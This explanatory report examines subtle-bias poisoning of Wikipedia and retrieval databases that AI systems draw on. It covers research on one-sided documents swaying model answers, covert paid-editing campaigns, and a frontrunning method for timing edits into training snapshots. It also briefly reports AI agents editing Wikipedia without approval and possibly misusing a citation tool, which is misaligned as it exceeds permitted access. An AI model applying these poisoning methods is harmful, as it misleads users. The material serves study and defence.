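# Subtle-bias poisoning of the knowledge bases that AI systems use

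## How AI systems use knowledge bases, and what makes corruption subtle

Chatbots and AI search engines take much of what they tell people from texts that people can still change, such as encyclopedias, scientific papers, company documents and web pages. A *knowledge base* is any maintained store of information that an AI system learns from or consults. To *poison* a knowledge base is to change it in order to alter what the system tells its users. *Subtle-bias poisoning* uses changes that together push answers in one direction. Unlike the obvious falsehoods of crude poisoning, each change looks legitimate, with a sober tone and often a real source, so a reviewer who checks the changes one at a time may find nothing to object to.

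### Four routes into an answer

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, gets most of its general knowledge from training. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a huge *corpus*, or collection of texts. The trained model does not keep the texts, so it cannot reliably trace a claim back to a sentence, and correcting the source has no effect on the model until developers train again on a newer copy. Wikipedia's share of the training material is uncertain. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) gives a figure of 3 to 5% for ChatGPT, but that figure goes back to a 2023 magazine article and is a poor guide to current models. Large technology companies still use Wikipedia content in bulk, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026). The foundation, which runs the encyclopedia, also reports falling traffic and fewer active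 editors, which plausibly leaves fewer people to notice a bad edit.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system fetches relevant passages from a database or the web when a user asks a question, and gives them to the model along with the question. A change to the source, including a correction, can therefore reach users as soon as the system indexes the new text.

Some systems look facts up in a *knowledge graph*, a database of links between things, such as "drug A treats disease B". The system turns the question into a query, the database returns the matching links, and the model puts them into a sentence. The links leave little room for slanted wording, but they can easily be false or missing, and a false link usually comes without any surrounding text that might raise doubts.

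An assistant may also keep a *saved memory* of notes from earlier conversations or tasks, which it adds to later questions. If a note summarises a slanted document, such as a web page, the slant can remain in the note after somebody corrects or removes the document.

### Retrieval, step by step

Suppose that a knowledge base contains this entry about an invented dam:

> The Halvery Dam is a hydroelectric dam on the Halvery River, completed in 2014. It supplies electricity to about 300,000 homes, and floods downstream have become rarer. The project displaced 4,200 people. A government audit in 2017 found that 1,100 of them had not received the compensation they were owed. Fish catches below the dam fell by a third between 2013 and 2019.

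Software first splits each document into passages. An entry this short would stay whole, but in a longer one the sections on electricity, resettlement and fishing would become separate passages, and a caveat in one might not accompany a claim in another. A second program, the encoder, then turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

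When a user asks "Was the Halvery Dam good for the valley?", the encoder turns the question into a list of the same length, and the system compares it with the stored lists. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, give the usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, for a question *q* and a passage *d*:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q) \rVert \, \lVert E(d) \rVert}$$

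Here *E* is the embedding. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lists' geometric lengths, so only their directions matter. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have many more), a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 1 with a passage at (6, 8), which points the same way, 0.96 with one at (4, 3), and 0 with one at (4, −3).

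The system ranks the passages by similarity to the question and passes only the best *k*, often five, to the model. This step is called *top-k retrieval*. The model then writes an answer from the question and those passages.

This procedure doesn't check whether the passages represent both sides of a dispute. A passage praising the dam and a passage opposing it can both lie very close to the question, because both are about what the dam did to the valley. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that every document a system retrieves may be highly relevant while the set covers only one side.

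### Three places out of five

Because *k* is small, the poisoned share of the corpus is a poor predictor of the poisoned share of the documents retrieved for a question. Three poisoned documents about the Halvery Dam make up 0.006% of a 52,000-document collection, but if all three rank among the five best matches, they make up 60% of the documents the model receives. Adding ten thousand poisoned documents about other subjects would not change this answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a detector that examines retrieved documents, and adds that extra clean documents in the retrieved set may dilute the poisoned ones.

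Yang and colleagues tested how a few one-sided documents shift a model's answers. They took about 52,000 documents and 210 questions on 42 disputed topics, and added between two and seven documents per topic, all arguing for the same side. The model received the five best-ranked documents for each question. A second model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 otherwise. With seven supporting documents per topic, the average score was +0.373, and with seven opposing ones it was −0.325. Those 294 additions made up about 0.56% of the collection, but on an average topic they were 18.9% of the documents that argued for or against the proposition. With only two additions per topic, or 0.16% of the collection, the averages were +0.115 and −0.129. The uncertainty ranges for these two averages only just exclude zero.

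A model that weighed the arguments in its documents should be less influenced by how many documents take each side. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) paired 1,635 yes-or-no questions with an average of nine web documents each, and four models' answers agreed with the majority of the documents in 68 to 73% of cases. This is weak evidence that the majority influenced the models, since they might have given the same answers without any documents, and the full set of documents reversed the initial answer on only 10 to 22% of the questions. For better evidence of cause and effect, Naphade took 200 questions and supplied only documents that opposed the model's initial answer. Distinct documents reversed the answer in 63 to 68% of cases, while reworded versions of a single document reversed it in 70 to 77%.

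So an attacker may be able to fill three places with one argument worded three ways. The effect weakened when the model also had documents from the other side. The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and larger ones generally shifted less. Still, Yang and colleagues found shifts in the attacker's direction with newer models from several developers, so scale has not eliminated the problem.

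An attacker often doesn't need a majority of the passages to change the answer to a plain factual question, because a single sentence can supply a date or a name. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) placed five false passages in the database for each of 100 questions and then removed them selectively. In 91 of the 92 cases where the model gave the attacker's answer, at least one of the passages was enough to produce it alone. The balance among passages matters most for questions that no single sentence can settle, and subtle bias mainly affects questions of that kind.

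Wikipedia is the largest single target for poisoning among the sites that AI systems cite, but most citations go elsewhere. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and recorded the pages they cited. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 1,189 citations. That was 3.64% of the total, or a little under one for every two answers that cited anything. The figure covers only visible citations, so it misses whatever the models had learned from Wikipedia in training. The results also depend on the questions asked. In a dataset built around commercial brands, *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the brands' own websites. It also found that Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers, whereas Perplexity averaged almost eight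 sources per answer in *Synthetic Sources?*.

### Four kinds of change

An editor who wants AI systems to speak well of the Halvery Dam can change the entry in four ways.

| Kind of change | What the editor does | What a fact-checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Replaces "1,100 of them" with "110 of them" | An error, if the checker opens the audit report |
| Altered emphasis or wording | Writes "resettled" for "displaced", and has the audit find that "3,100 of the 4,200 had received everything they were owed, with 1,100 cases outstanding" | The same figures as before |
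| Omission | Deletes the sentence on fish catches, with the edit note "trimmed detail" | Nothing false in what remains |
| One-sided selection of true statements | Adds three sentences with sources: new irrigation for farms, an engineering prize, a school that the operator paid for | Three true statements |

Only the false statement gives a fact-checker something to refute. The reworded audit sentence still contains every number, but it now opens with the people who got their money, and a model that condenses the entry to two lines may well keep the opening and drop the rest. Because of the omission, the entry no longer covers whether the dam harmed fishing. Unless another source fills the gap, a model asked about this may answer that there is no known harm.

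One-sided selection only adds material. The additions to the original entry lower the share of sentences about harm from three out of five to three out of eight. In a retrieval database, the same method means adding whole documents, which then compete for the five places. Yang and colleagues did this, and two human annotators checked 252 of the added documents. After review, the annotators judged that every one rested on verifiable claims and argued clearly for one side.

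In practice the kinds overlap. A softer wording often drops a number, which makes it partly an omission. Any of the last three edits could also be good editing, since encyclopedia entries do need trimming and the school may deserve a mention. A pattern across edits is what reveals a campaign. For example, the same few accounts might trim compensation audits out of the entries on eleven dams, all belonging to one operator, and never trim anything that flatters the operator. A reviewer has to compare the edits to see this, and most review happens one edit at a time.

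### Neighbouring problems

Vandals damage a text without caring much whether readers notice. An insult in the middle of an entry on dams is easy to spot, and it does not shift an AI system's answers about dams in any consistent direction.

Honest error is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because a typing mistake can produce the same "110" as a deliberate change. But honest errors should favour the dam in some cases and not in others. Honest bias is harder still to distinguish, because an engineer who loves dams may edit in their favour for years without any wish to mislead, and the text will look just like the work of a paid campaign. Comparing texts can establish slant, but not the intent that poisoning requires. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as payments or links between accounts.

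*Prompt injection* places instructions to the model inside a document, often where a human reader won't see them, such as in white text on a white page. The aim is to make the model follow the planted command instead of doing its task. A subtly biased passage contains no command. The model still summarises its sources as intended, but the sources themselves are biased.

A *backdoor* ties some behaviour to a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the question. Without the trigger the system behaves normally, so ordinary tests may never reveal the backdoor. Subtle bias needs no trigger and affects answers to ordinary questions on the subject it targets.

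According to Wu and Saxena, false claims, planted instructions and triggers all leave "fingerprints" that existing defences look for: a claim that contradicts a trusted reference, a sentence phrased as an order, or a few words that attract an abnormal share of the model's internal attention. A true, well-written passage that argues for one side has none of these. An attacker can combine the two approaches by adding a phrase to a subtly slanted document to raise its ranking. A defence could then detect the phrase, but not the slant.

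### Biased compared with what?

Calling the altered dam entry biased means comparing it with a *baseline*, and the obvious one is the entry before the edits. Wu and Saxena take this approach for open questions in general. Whether a government should tighten its carbon regulations has no answer that everyone would accept as neutral, so they measure bias as the change in an answer's stance between the clean database and the poisoned one. This avoids having to decide what a perfectly balanced answer would be.

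This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenters hold the clean copy, but elsewhere there may not be one. If a campaign began six years ago, a snapshot from last year already contains most of its changes, so comparing it with today's version will show little difference. Legitimate edits also change answers. When an editor adds a new audit of the dam, answers about compensation will shift, as they should.

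The baseline can itself be slanted. Suppose the dam operator's press office wrote the original Halvery entry and left out the audit. If an independent editor later adds the audit, answers will shift against the dam, and this correction will look the same as an attack in a before-and-after measure. An auditor could instead compare the entry with outside sources, such as court records or the research literature, but someone would have to choose those sources and defend the choice.

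Models also have biases of their own. Before they received any documents, the four models in Naphade's study gave "yes" an average probability between 0.55 and 0.68, on questions for which the collected evidence was split almost evenly (7,428 documents for "yes" and 7,630 for "no"). An attacker who wants the answer to be "yes" therefore starts with an advantage that doesn't come from the documents.

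Using a fixed midpoint does not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues measure distance from zero, the point at which supporting and opposing answers cancel out, and they warn that a score compatible with zero does not establish balance. Their figures show why. On the same questions and with the same retrieved documents, Google's Gemma-4-31B averaged +0.318 with the supporting documents and −0.095 with the opposing ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged +0.370 and −0.424. Gemma's answers probably favoured support to begin with, so the opposing documents first had to cancel that lean. Judged by score alone, Gemma's answers with the opposing documents look closer to neutral than DeepSeek's, even though both models were given the same one-sided documents.

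## A covert paid-editing network on Wikipedia

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, an independent British newsroom, alleged in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (January 2026) that the public relations firm Portland Communications had arranged hidden changes to its clients' Wikipedia pages. According to the Bureau, Portland passed the work to middlemen, including a contractor called Web3 Consulting. The changes favoured Qatar and one of Libya's rival governments, as well as the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), a farming programme that the Gates Foundation helps to fund. The changes came from a network of 26 *sockpuppets* (accounts that one person runs while posing as different people), which was active for almost a decade. Wikipedia's volunteers blocked some of the accounts from 2020 and exposed the whole network in 2024.

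The evidence for the edits is stronger than the evidence for who paid for them. Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, with the account name and time of each edit, so anyone can check the changes. The alleged commission left no public record, so for that claim the Bureau relied on six former Portland employees who had been involved in some of the work and whose identities it protects. Wikipedia banned the accounts on suspicion of paid editing, which does not prove that a particular firm paid.

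Portland and Qatar did not respond when the Bureau contacted them. After publication, Portland said that it had not endorsed editing Wikipedia pages, that the practice was never widespread among its employees, and that current staff did not engage in it. This statement does not rule out that some former staff did what the Bureau describes. Neither of the Bureau's newsletters on the case includes a response from Web3 Consulting.

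Portland had faced similar complaints in 2012, when a British member of parliament found that the firm had tried to remove a client's lager from a Wikipedia page on the term "wife-beater", a nickname for the beer. Portland did not deny making changes but argued that it had made them openly and within the rules. In 2013, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked or banned more than 250 accounts in an investigation of another firm, Wiki-PR. The Wikimedia Foundation then changed its terms of use so that paid editors, including middlemen, must disclose who they work for, even if everything they add is true. The British industry has a stricter rule of its own. Ethical Marketing News reported in *CIPR raises concerns over PR firm's unethical editing of Wikipedia* that the Chartered Institute of Public Relations tells its members never to edit an entry for a client, except to remove vandalism.

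### What the edits changed

On the AGRA page, an account changed the target date for the programme's goals from 2020 to 2021, which makes a programme that has missed its deadline look as though it still has time. To show that the new date was false, a reviewer would have to find the original plan. If AGRA had extended its deadline in the meantime, 2021 could be correct as the current target and still misleading about the original one. A planted change of one year also looks just like an accidental error, and small numerical errors are common on Wikipedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues labelled 331 facts that contradicted other Wikipedia text, and 23% of the contradictions were off by a single unit, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write about the project.

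The network also deleted the page's section on evaluations. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by U.S. Right to Know, describes the deleted material as criticism and independent evaluations of the organisation's performance. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group critical of AGRA, but on this point it reports the Bureau's findings. Other edits removed or obscured mentions of a major terrorist-financing court case involving Qatari businessmen. These edits could leave readers unaware of the evaluations or the case even if all the remaining text was true.

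The edits to Qatar's pages mainly changed emphasis. According to the former employees, the client didn't want people to see the worst material straight away. The Bureau compared versions of the pages and found that editors had added caveats to negative coverage or placed it below more favourable material. Readers who continued to the end could still find the criticism.

These kinds of edit should affect AI systems differently. A retrieval system ranks passages rather than whole pages, so a paragraph on the deaths of migrant workers can still rank first for a question about migrant workers even if it is far down the page. Reordering matters more when a model summarises a whole page or the system fetches only the opening. Deletion matters in all these cases, because the evaluations of AGRA's results are no longer on the page to be retrieved or summarised. Any answer that repeats the target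 would also repeat the changed year.

Those are predictions from the way the systems work. No known study has measured the Portland edits' effect on any chatbot's answers. Wikipedia still has the old versions, so a researcher could test the effect on retrieval by putting the AGRA page from before the edits into one database and the edited page into another, keeping everything else equal, and asking a model the same questions with each. The effect on trained models would be much harder to establish, because it depends on which snapshot of Wikipedia each developer used.

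Copies of Wikipedia's content would also make slanted edits harder to repair. *Every view on the 25th anniversary of everything* (Bri and Smallbones, 2026) reports the Wikimedia Foundation's January 2026 announcement that Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were among the companies paying for fast, structured access to Wikipedia's content in bulk. It also describes tests by The Guardian in which ChatGPT seemed to repeat claims from Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, where those claims disagreed with Wikipedia. Grokipedia took much of its text from Wikipedia. If a copy includes a slanted passage, restoring the original on Wikipedia doesn't help the people and programs that use the copy. In The Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, says of information in general that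 a barely noticeable edit is very hard to withdraw once it has entered the information stream.

### How an edit passes review

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately, so review normally comes afterwards. Software and volunteers look for several signs of trouble, and the one-digit change to the AGRA page shows few of them.

Scoring programs are the first check on new edits. ClueBot NG, which has fought vandalism since 2010, uses a neural network to estimate how likely an edit is to be vandalism and automatically reverts it if the estimate is high enough. ORES began scoring edits for human reviewers in 2015, and newer models have since replaced it. These programs rely on measurable features such as swear words, repeated letters, the amount of text removed and the age of the account. An edit from an established account that changes a 0 to a 1 produces hardly any signal.

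Developers train these programs on edits that volunteers have already judged. When volunteers overlook a slanted edit, it can enter the training data as a good edit, and the program then rates similar edits as low-risk. As a result, the software mostly finds more of the kinds of edits that human reviewers already recognise.

The *edit filter* instead can log, tag or block edits that meet written conditions, such as a new account emptying a whole section. It is the only automatic check that the deletion of AGRA's evaluation section might have triggered. But editors remove sections for good reasons every day, because the text is out of date, repeats another page or has poor sources. A deletion by an older account, with a plausible note explaining it, would look like one of these routine removals.

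Volunteers also patrol recent changes, and many sort them by the programs' scores. A patroller sees the old and new text side by side and decides, often in seconds, whether the difference looks harmful. This works well for insults, but to judge the AGRA date, the patroller would have to look outside Wikipedia for the programme's founding documents. An edit with a low score may also never reach a patroller.

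*Watchlists* bring in people who know the subject. Registered editors pick pages to follow and receive a list of changes to them. An editor who remembered the original target could spot the wrong year at once, even if the wording raised no suspicion. Watchlists therefore offer the best chance of catching a subtle change, but they depend on how many active editors follow a page and how closely they read. A page about an agricultural alliance probably has far fewer such editors than a page about a head of state.

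Wikipedia's sourcing rules require a reliable published source for any statement that someone is likely to challenge. Reviewers can easily apply this requirement to added text by checking that it has a reference and that the reference supports it. The requirement is much less useful against deletions, because editors don't need a source to remove text. A separate neutrality rule requires a page to reflect the balance of the published sources. This rule does cover the edits to Qatar's pages, but enforcing it means reading the sources, judging their balance and persuading other editors of that judgment, which few people will do just because a paragraph has moved.

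In *sockpuppet investigations*, volunteers look for links between accounts by comparing the pages they edit, the hours they are active, and their phrasing. A small group of trusted editors can also compare technical data such as network addresses, which Wikipedia keeps for only about three months. Investigators need an initial suspicion to know which accounts' histories to compare, and if the 26 accounts had shared the work equally, each history would have contained less than 4% of the work. An investigation may also catch only some of the accounts. After the 2020 blocks, the remaining accounts had about four more years to edit.

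Small edits therefore fare better at nearly every stage, because they receive lower scores and give patrollers less to object to. Fittarelli told the Bureau that professional manipulators know this and expect small, incremental changes to last longer.

### How long such changes last

The best available measurement concerns errors that nobody planted. In *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025), which The Signpost summarises, Shi, Yu and colleagues traced 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted scientific papers. They classed 71.6% as problematic, because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without mentioning it in the text. These citations lasted for a median of 1,344 days, about three years and eight months.

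To see what such a median implies, suppose that editors correct these citations at a constant rate. The share *S* still standing after *t* days would then be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/1344}$$

which gives about 98% after a month and 83% after a year. The real rate surely varies, but with a median this long most of the errors would still be there whenever somebody copied the encyclopedia.

Shi and colleagues also found that correction tended to be faster where there were signs of human attention. Citations of highly cited papers took longer to correct, perhaps because editors are less likely to check an authoritative source. The program RetractionBot adds a prominent notice to the reference list, where an editor is likely to see it, but the sentence that relies on the retracted paper stays unchanged until a person rewrites it.

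It is uncertain how far this applies to deliberate slant. When a journal retracts a paper, the Wikipedia page does not change, so nothing appears on editors' watchlists. A planted edit does appear there, so it is most likely to be caught in its first days. But reviewers can check citations against a public list of retracted papers, and no such list exists for slanted sentences. The lack of a list probably matters more once an edit has survived its first few weeks.

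Even public exposure does not guarantee a correction. Semnani and colleagues cite a contradiction about a French dukedom, which one page dates to 1515 and another to 1492. Other researchers had published this contradiction in a 2021 dataset, but The Signpost found it still uncorrected in late 2025.

The AGRA page followed a similar course. Wikipedia had exposed the whole network by 2024, but editors restored the page only after the Bureau published its findings in January 2026, according to The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026). The changes outlasted the exposure of the accounts by at least a year. A blocked account's earlier edits stay in place unless someone reviews them page by page.

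### The pages about Jeffrey Epstein

The financier Jeffrey Epstein, who was convicted in Florida in 2008 of soliciting a minor for prostitution, paid for a similar campaign on a page that many people watched, with a different result. *I have been asked by Jeffrey Epstein* (Smallbones, 2020) reconstructs the edits from Wikipedia's page histories. Emails that a US congressional committee released in November 2025 contain the plans and progress reports of the people working for him.

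Editors created Epstein's page in August 2006, a week after his first indictment, and within hours cited a news report on the indictment. In July 2007 an anonymous editor removed the charge and its source and added compliments. About a dozen similar edits followed by October. Between then and February 2008, one anonymous editor made six large deletions of material on the allegations. When other editors restored the text, Epstein's supporters added praise above it, which pushed the criminal case to the bottom of the page. The Bureau later found the same method used on Qatar's pages.

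Some of the edits were very small. In late 2010 one account changed the word "girls" to "escorts", which made the victims of a crime sound like participants, and removed the page from the category "American sex offenders". Another editor restored the category at least once. In December a reputation manager told Epstein that his entry was now "pretty tame", with the bad material muted and near the bottom. A Wikipedia editor commenting on Smallbones's report pointed to a large batch of promotional changes from November 2010 that others reverted the following March.

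A year later, another account removed the conviction and explained that Epstein had asked for a biography without "scandals or disreputable content". In January 2012, administrators blocked this account and another that had made similar edits. By then Epstein's publicist had already told him that the contractors could push the bad material into subsections but did not seem able to remove it. Smallbones's *Epstein's obsessions* (2026) reproduces an email in which another correspondent complained that the page was under "lockdown", with a single hostile editor approving changes. The sourcing rules had blocked direct praise, and the writer saw one way forward, which was to get favourable stories into the mainstream press and then cite them.

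The same people had much more success on a less prominent page. In March 2013 an account with apparent links to Epstein took over a draft article on his foundation and wrote nearly all of it. A reviewer accepted the article that August. It stated that the foundation funded projects worth $200 million a year, but financial statements later published by The New York Times show less than $20 million over 18 years, so the claim was at least 180 times too high. The article also included a short biography of Epstein that omitted his conviction. The account's last edit, in January 2015, removed the words "convicted paedophile" from the page. Administrators blocked the account in November 2019, after the newspaper's report and almost five years after it had stopped editing.

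The two results most plausibly differ because the pages received different amounts of attention. Reporters, administrators and ordinary editors returned to the biography for years. The foundation's page got one formal check, and the reviewer let through a financial claim that was wildly wrong. Wikipedia protects its pages very unevenly, so how well it protects famous ones is a poor guide to the rest. The attention AGRA's page gets is probably closer to the foundation's than to the biography's.

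The campaign may have had some effect even on the biography. In 2013, staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consulted the page while deciding whether to take Epstein's money. MIT's later independent report found six sentences or paragraphs that could have warned them, but also statements that could be read as weakening the allegations. MIT accepted the donation, although the page contained enough information to justify refusing it. Smallbones argues that the softer passages made the warning easier to ignore.

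### How hard is it to publish misinformation?

In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post that used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's investigation as evidence that Wikipedia is corrupt and presented Grokipedia as a source that nobody could corrupt. The Bureau called this a complete distortion. It said the investigation had shown how difficult it is to make paid edits that break the rules, and its original article had already stated that "it is hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia".

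There is good evidence that Wikipedia can detect and resist covert editing. According to the Bureau, Portland turned to a middleman because others had caught it editing before, and one former employee recalled that the question was how to continue "without getting caught". Volunteers eventually found and banned the network without access to anyone's invoices. Epstein hired one person after another over several years but still could not remove his conviction from his biography. Because Wikipedia's history is public, the Bureau could compare versions long afterwards, and editors could restore AGRA's page. Few company databases or commercial websites would let an outsider do either.

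The Bureau's claim may hold for false statements on well-watched pages, but it is weaker for two other kinds of change. The first is a false statement on a page that few people watch, where even a gross falsehood can pass, as the article on Epstein's foundation shows. The second is slant that adds no false statement, such as deleting an evaluation or moving a paragraph down the page. Much of what the Portland network allegedly did was of this second kind.

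Known cases can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because a campaign that nobody notices goes unrecorded. There is little reason to think Portland's was the last. In *Epstein's obsessions*, Smallbones cites another Bureau report that in September 2025 an editor removed details about Epstein from the page of Peter Mandelson, Britain's former ambassador to the United States. Wikipedia later banned this editor and another for undeclared paid editing. Smallbones adds that there is no indication that Mandelson was connected to the edits.

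### Judging coordination apart from opinion

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that settles the most serious disputes, rules on editors' conduct rather than the slant of their edits. If slant alone justified a ban, each side in a political dispute would demand that administrators remove the other. In its decisions on Israel–Palestine editing, for example, the committee ruled against people on both sides.

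In January 2024 the committee found that one or more banned editors had been *canvassing*, or recruiting sympathetic people to sway a discussion, since at least October 2023. According to the motion recorded on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard*, which lists the discussions they targeted, these editors had also asked others to make "proxy edits" on their behalf to promote a pro-Israel point of view. The offences were canvassing and evading a ban, and an editor in good standing could have argued openly for the same view without breaking any rule.

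The committee applied the same standard to the other side. The Jerusalem Post reported two indefinite bans and restrictions on three more editors after attempts at canvassing (*Wikipedia suspends pro-Palestine editors coordinating efforts behind the scenes*). In April 2025 the committee announced that it had banned two editors for misconduct outside Wikipedia and reviewed a 244-page dossier on a chat channel run by the group Tech for Palestine (Jewish Journal, *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct*, 2025). Both publications have a recognisable position on the dispute, and some editors quoted in Jewish Journal thought the decision toothless. The evidence in the dossier came from outside Wikipedia. Page histories can show that several accounts supported the same change, but people who agree will do that without coordinating.

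A broader case ended in early 2025. The Signpost (2024) reported that one analysis submitted as evidence found factions that voted on renaming pages according to their views of the conflict. Other evidence described sockpuppetry and repeated votes that wore opponents down. The committee banned eight editors from both sides. *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, in The Forward, explains that the bans punished behaviour such as repeatedly overriding other people's revisions, closing debates unilaterally, insulting opponents and misrepresenting sources, and implied no judgement about content. Of these behaviours, only misrepresenting sources has to be identified by comparing the text with what the sources say.

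The decision also let administrators impose a new restriction, which *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) describes. In any 30-day period, no more than a third of a sanctioned editor's edits to articles and their discussion pages may be in the conflict area. Separately, only accounts with at least 500 edits over at least 30 days may change pages in that area. Both rules make a network harder to run, because each account has to do a good deal of ordinary editing for every edit that serves the campaign. A patient firm with a paying client could still do that work.

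This approach works well against a paid network. Wikipedia's volunteers could ban the 26 accounts by establishing that the accounts were connected and probably paid, without agreeing on what a fair page about Qatar would say. But a ruling on conduct doesn't undo the edits, which helps explain why AGRA's page remained altered after the accounts were banned. Removing the slant requires a separate decision about content, and a page with few watchers may have nobody to make it.

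### Review capacity in 2026

Wikipedia's reviewers face a growing amount of machine-written text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped write about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024. A year later, when editors debated a faster way to delete such articles, one reviewer described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In March 2026 the English edition prohibited the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text, though editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing and to translate articles from other languages. An edit filter has checked for likely AI text since December 2025, and another has checked for citations that probably came from a chatbot since September 2026. The editing software also warns users who paste text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data.

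These measures target bulk and careless editing. They would have done little against the Portland edits, because changing a digit, deleting a section or moving a paragraph doesn't require a language model. People who do use one can also hide it better now. Bri and Smallbones describe a plug-in that turns Wikipedia's own guide to the signs of AI writing into a list of things for the model to avoid. The ban may still help indirectly if it leaves reviewers more time for other edits, but enforcing it may equally take up their time.

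A backlog of article reviews suggests that Wikipedia's volunteers are short of time. In 2020 they began to re-examine older "featured articles", which Wikipedia's editors had rated as their best work. They started with 4,526 articles from before 2016, and almost 4,000 were still waiting in February 2026, as the Wikipedia editor Z1720 reports in *Maintenance crews continue to slog through Wikipedia's oldest Featured Articles* (2026). Such a review is one of the few times somebody reads a whole page for balance and accuracy without a recent edit prompting it.

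AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have also begun to edit Wikipedia. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported edits that it believes came from agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, practice areas separate from the encyclopedia's articles, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, which the Foundation suspects was an attempt to fetch data from other sites through the tool. It found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate with each other or had compromised any data. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval for these edits.

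The report contains no evidence that agents have slanted an article. Its clearest evidence concerns the workload they create. The agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts. The Foundation also describes the effort it took to investigate the activity and attribute it to an operator, and warns that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale, which volunteers would have to find and undo.

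Attribution could be even harder if someone used AI agents to run a campaign like the one the Bureau describes. Volunteers could recognise the habits of the person behind the 26 accounts, and employees involved in the alleged client work later talked to a reporter. An operator using agents could give each account its own style and working hours, and would need few colleagues who might later reveal the campaign.

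## Wikipedia snapshots and what a model learns in training

Training sets that include Wikipedia usually take it from a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole encyclopedia at one moment, because Wikipedia forbids programs from scraping its live pages. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that if the snapshot software copies a page after a bad edit and before anyone reverts it, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently. Volunteers may repair the live page within minutes, but the repair appears only in the next snapshot.

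Someone who edited at a random moment would rarely be so lucky, but in 2022 the timing was easy to predict. The software started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The Wikimedia Foundation also published live statistics on each run, so an attacker could use the time the software reached a page in one run to estimate when it would reach that page in the next. Carlini and colleagues use the term *frontrunning* for an attack that exploits this predictability.

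### Where the 6.5% comes from

The researchers estimated how often a timed edit would still be in place when the software copied the page. The estimate depended on how accurately an attacker could predict the time of copying and on how long bad edits last. They thought it unethical to plant edits, so they used only public records of other people's edits.

Wikipedia doesn't record when the software copied each page, but comparing a snapshot with the edit histories shows which edits were copied and which came too late. This narrows the time of copying to an interval. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of that time, which could itself be wrong by up to 27 minutes on average.

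To estimate how long bad edits last, the researchers examined 18 months of Wikipedia edits, from January 2021 to June 2022. They searched the edit notes for phrases that editors commonly use when undoing a change, and assumed that each such edit undid the one just before it. About 32% of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour.

The share of timed edits that would end up in the snapshot is then at least

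$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} c_i(a)\,\bigl(1 - p_i(a)\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the set of articles, and *a* is how long after the predicted moment the attacker edits (a negative value means before it). The term *c* is 1 if the edit comes before the earliest moment the software could have copied article *i*, and 0 otherwise. The term *p* is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the latest such moment.

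Suppose the software copied a page between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit made at 13:50 is certainly in time, but it is sure to be included only if it lasts an hour, until 14:50, so it adds about 0.32 to the sum. An edit made at 14:05 adds nothing, although it may well have been in time. Predictions are often off by half an hour, so many edits would come too late by this strict test, and others would come early, giving editors longer to revert them. With the best choice of *a*, the average over all articles was 0.065.

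The 6.5% figure is easier to understand as a success rate than as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could modify, which is how people often quote it. Someone who edited 1,000 pages once each might get about 65 of the edits into a snapshot. Altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia would mean editing every article in it within about a day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and blocks on network addresses would probably prevent an attacker from reaching that figure. They also chose the best *a* with hindsight. But they allowed only one attempt per page, and an attacker interested in a few pages could keep trying.

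The same calculation for 35 other languages gave success rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these languages, 22 were easier targets than English. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is more predictable. Training sets for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

All of these figures are projections, and the researchers knew of no real attack on a training set of this size. They reported the problem to Wikimedia staff, who acknowledged it.

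### Edits that need no timing

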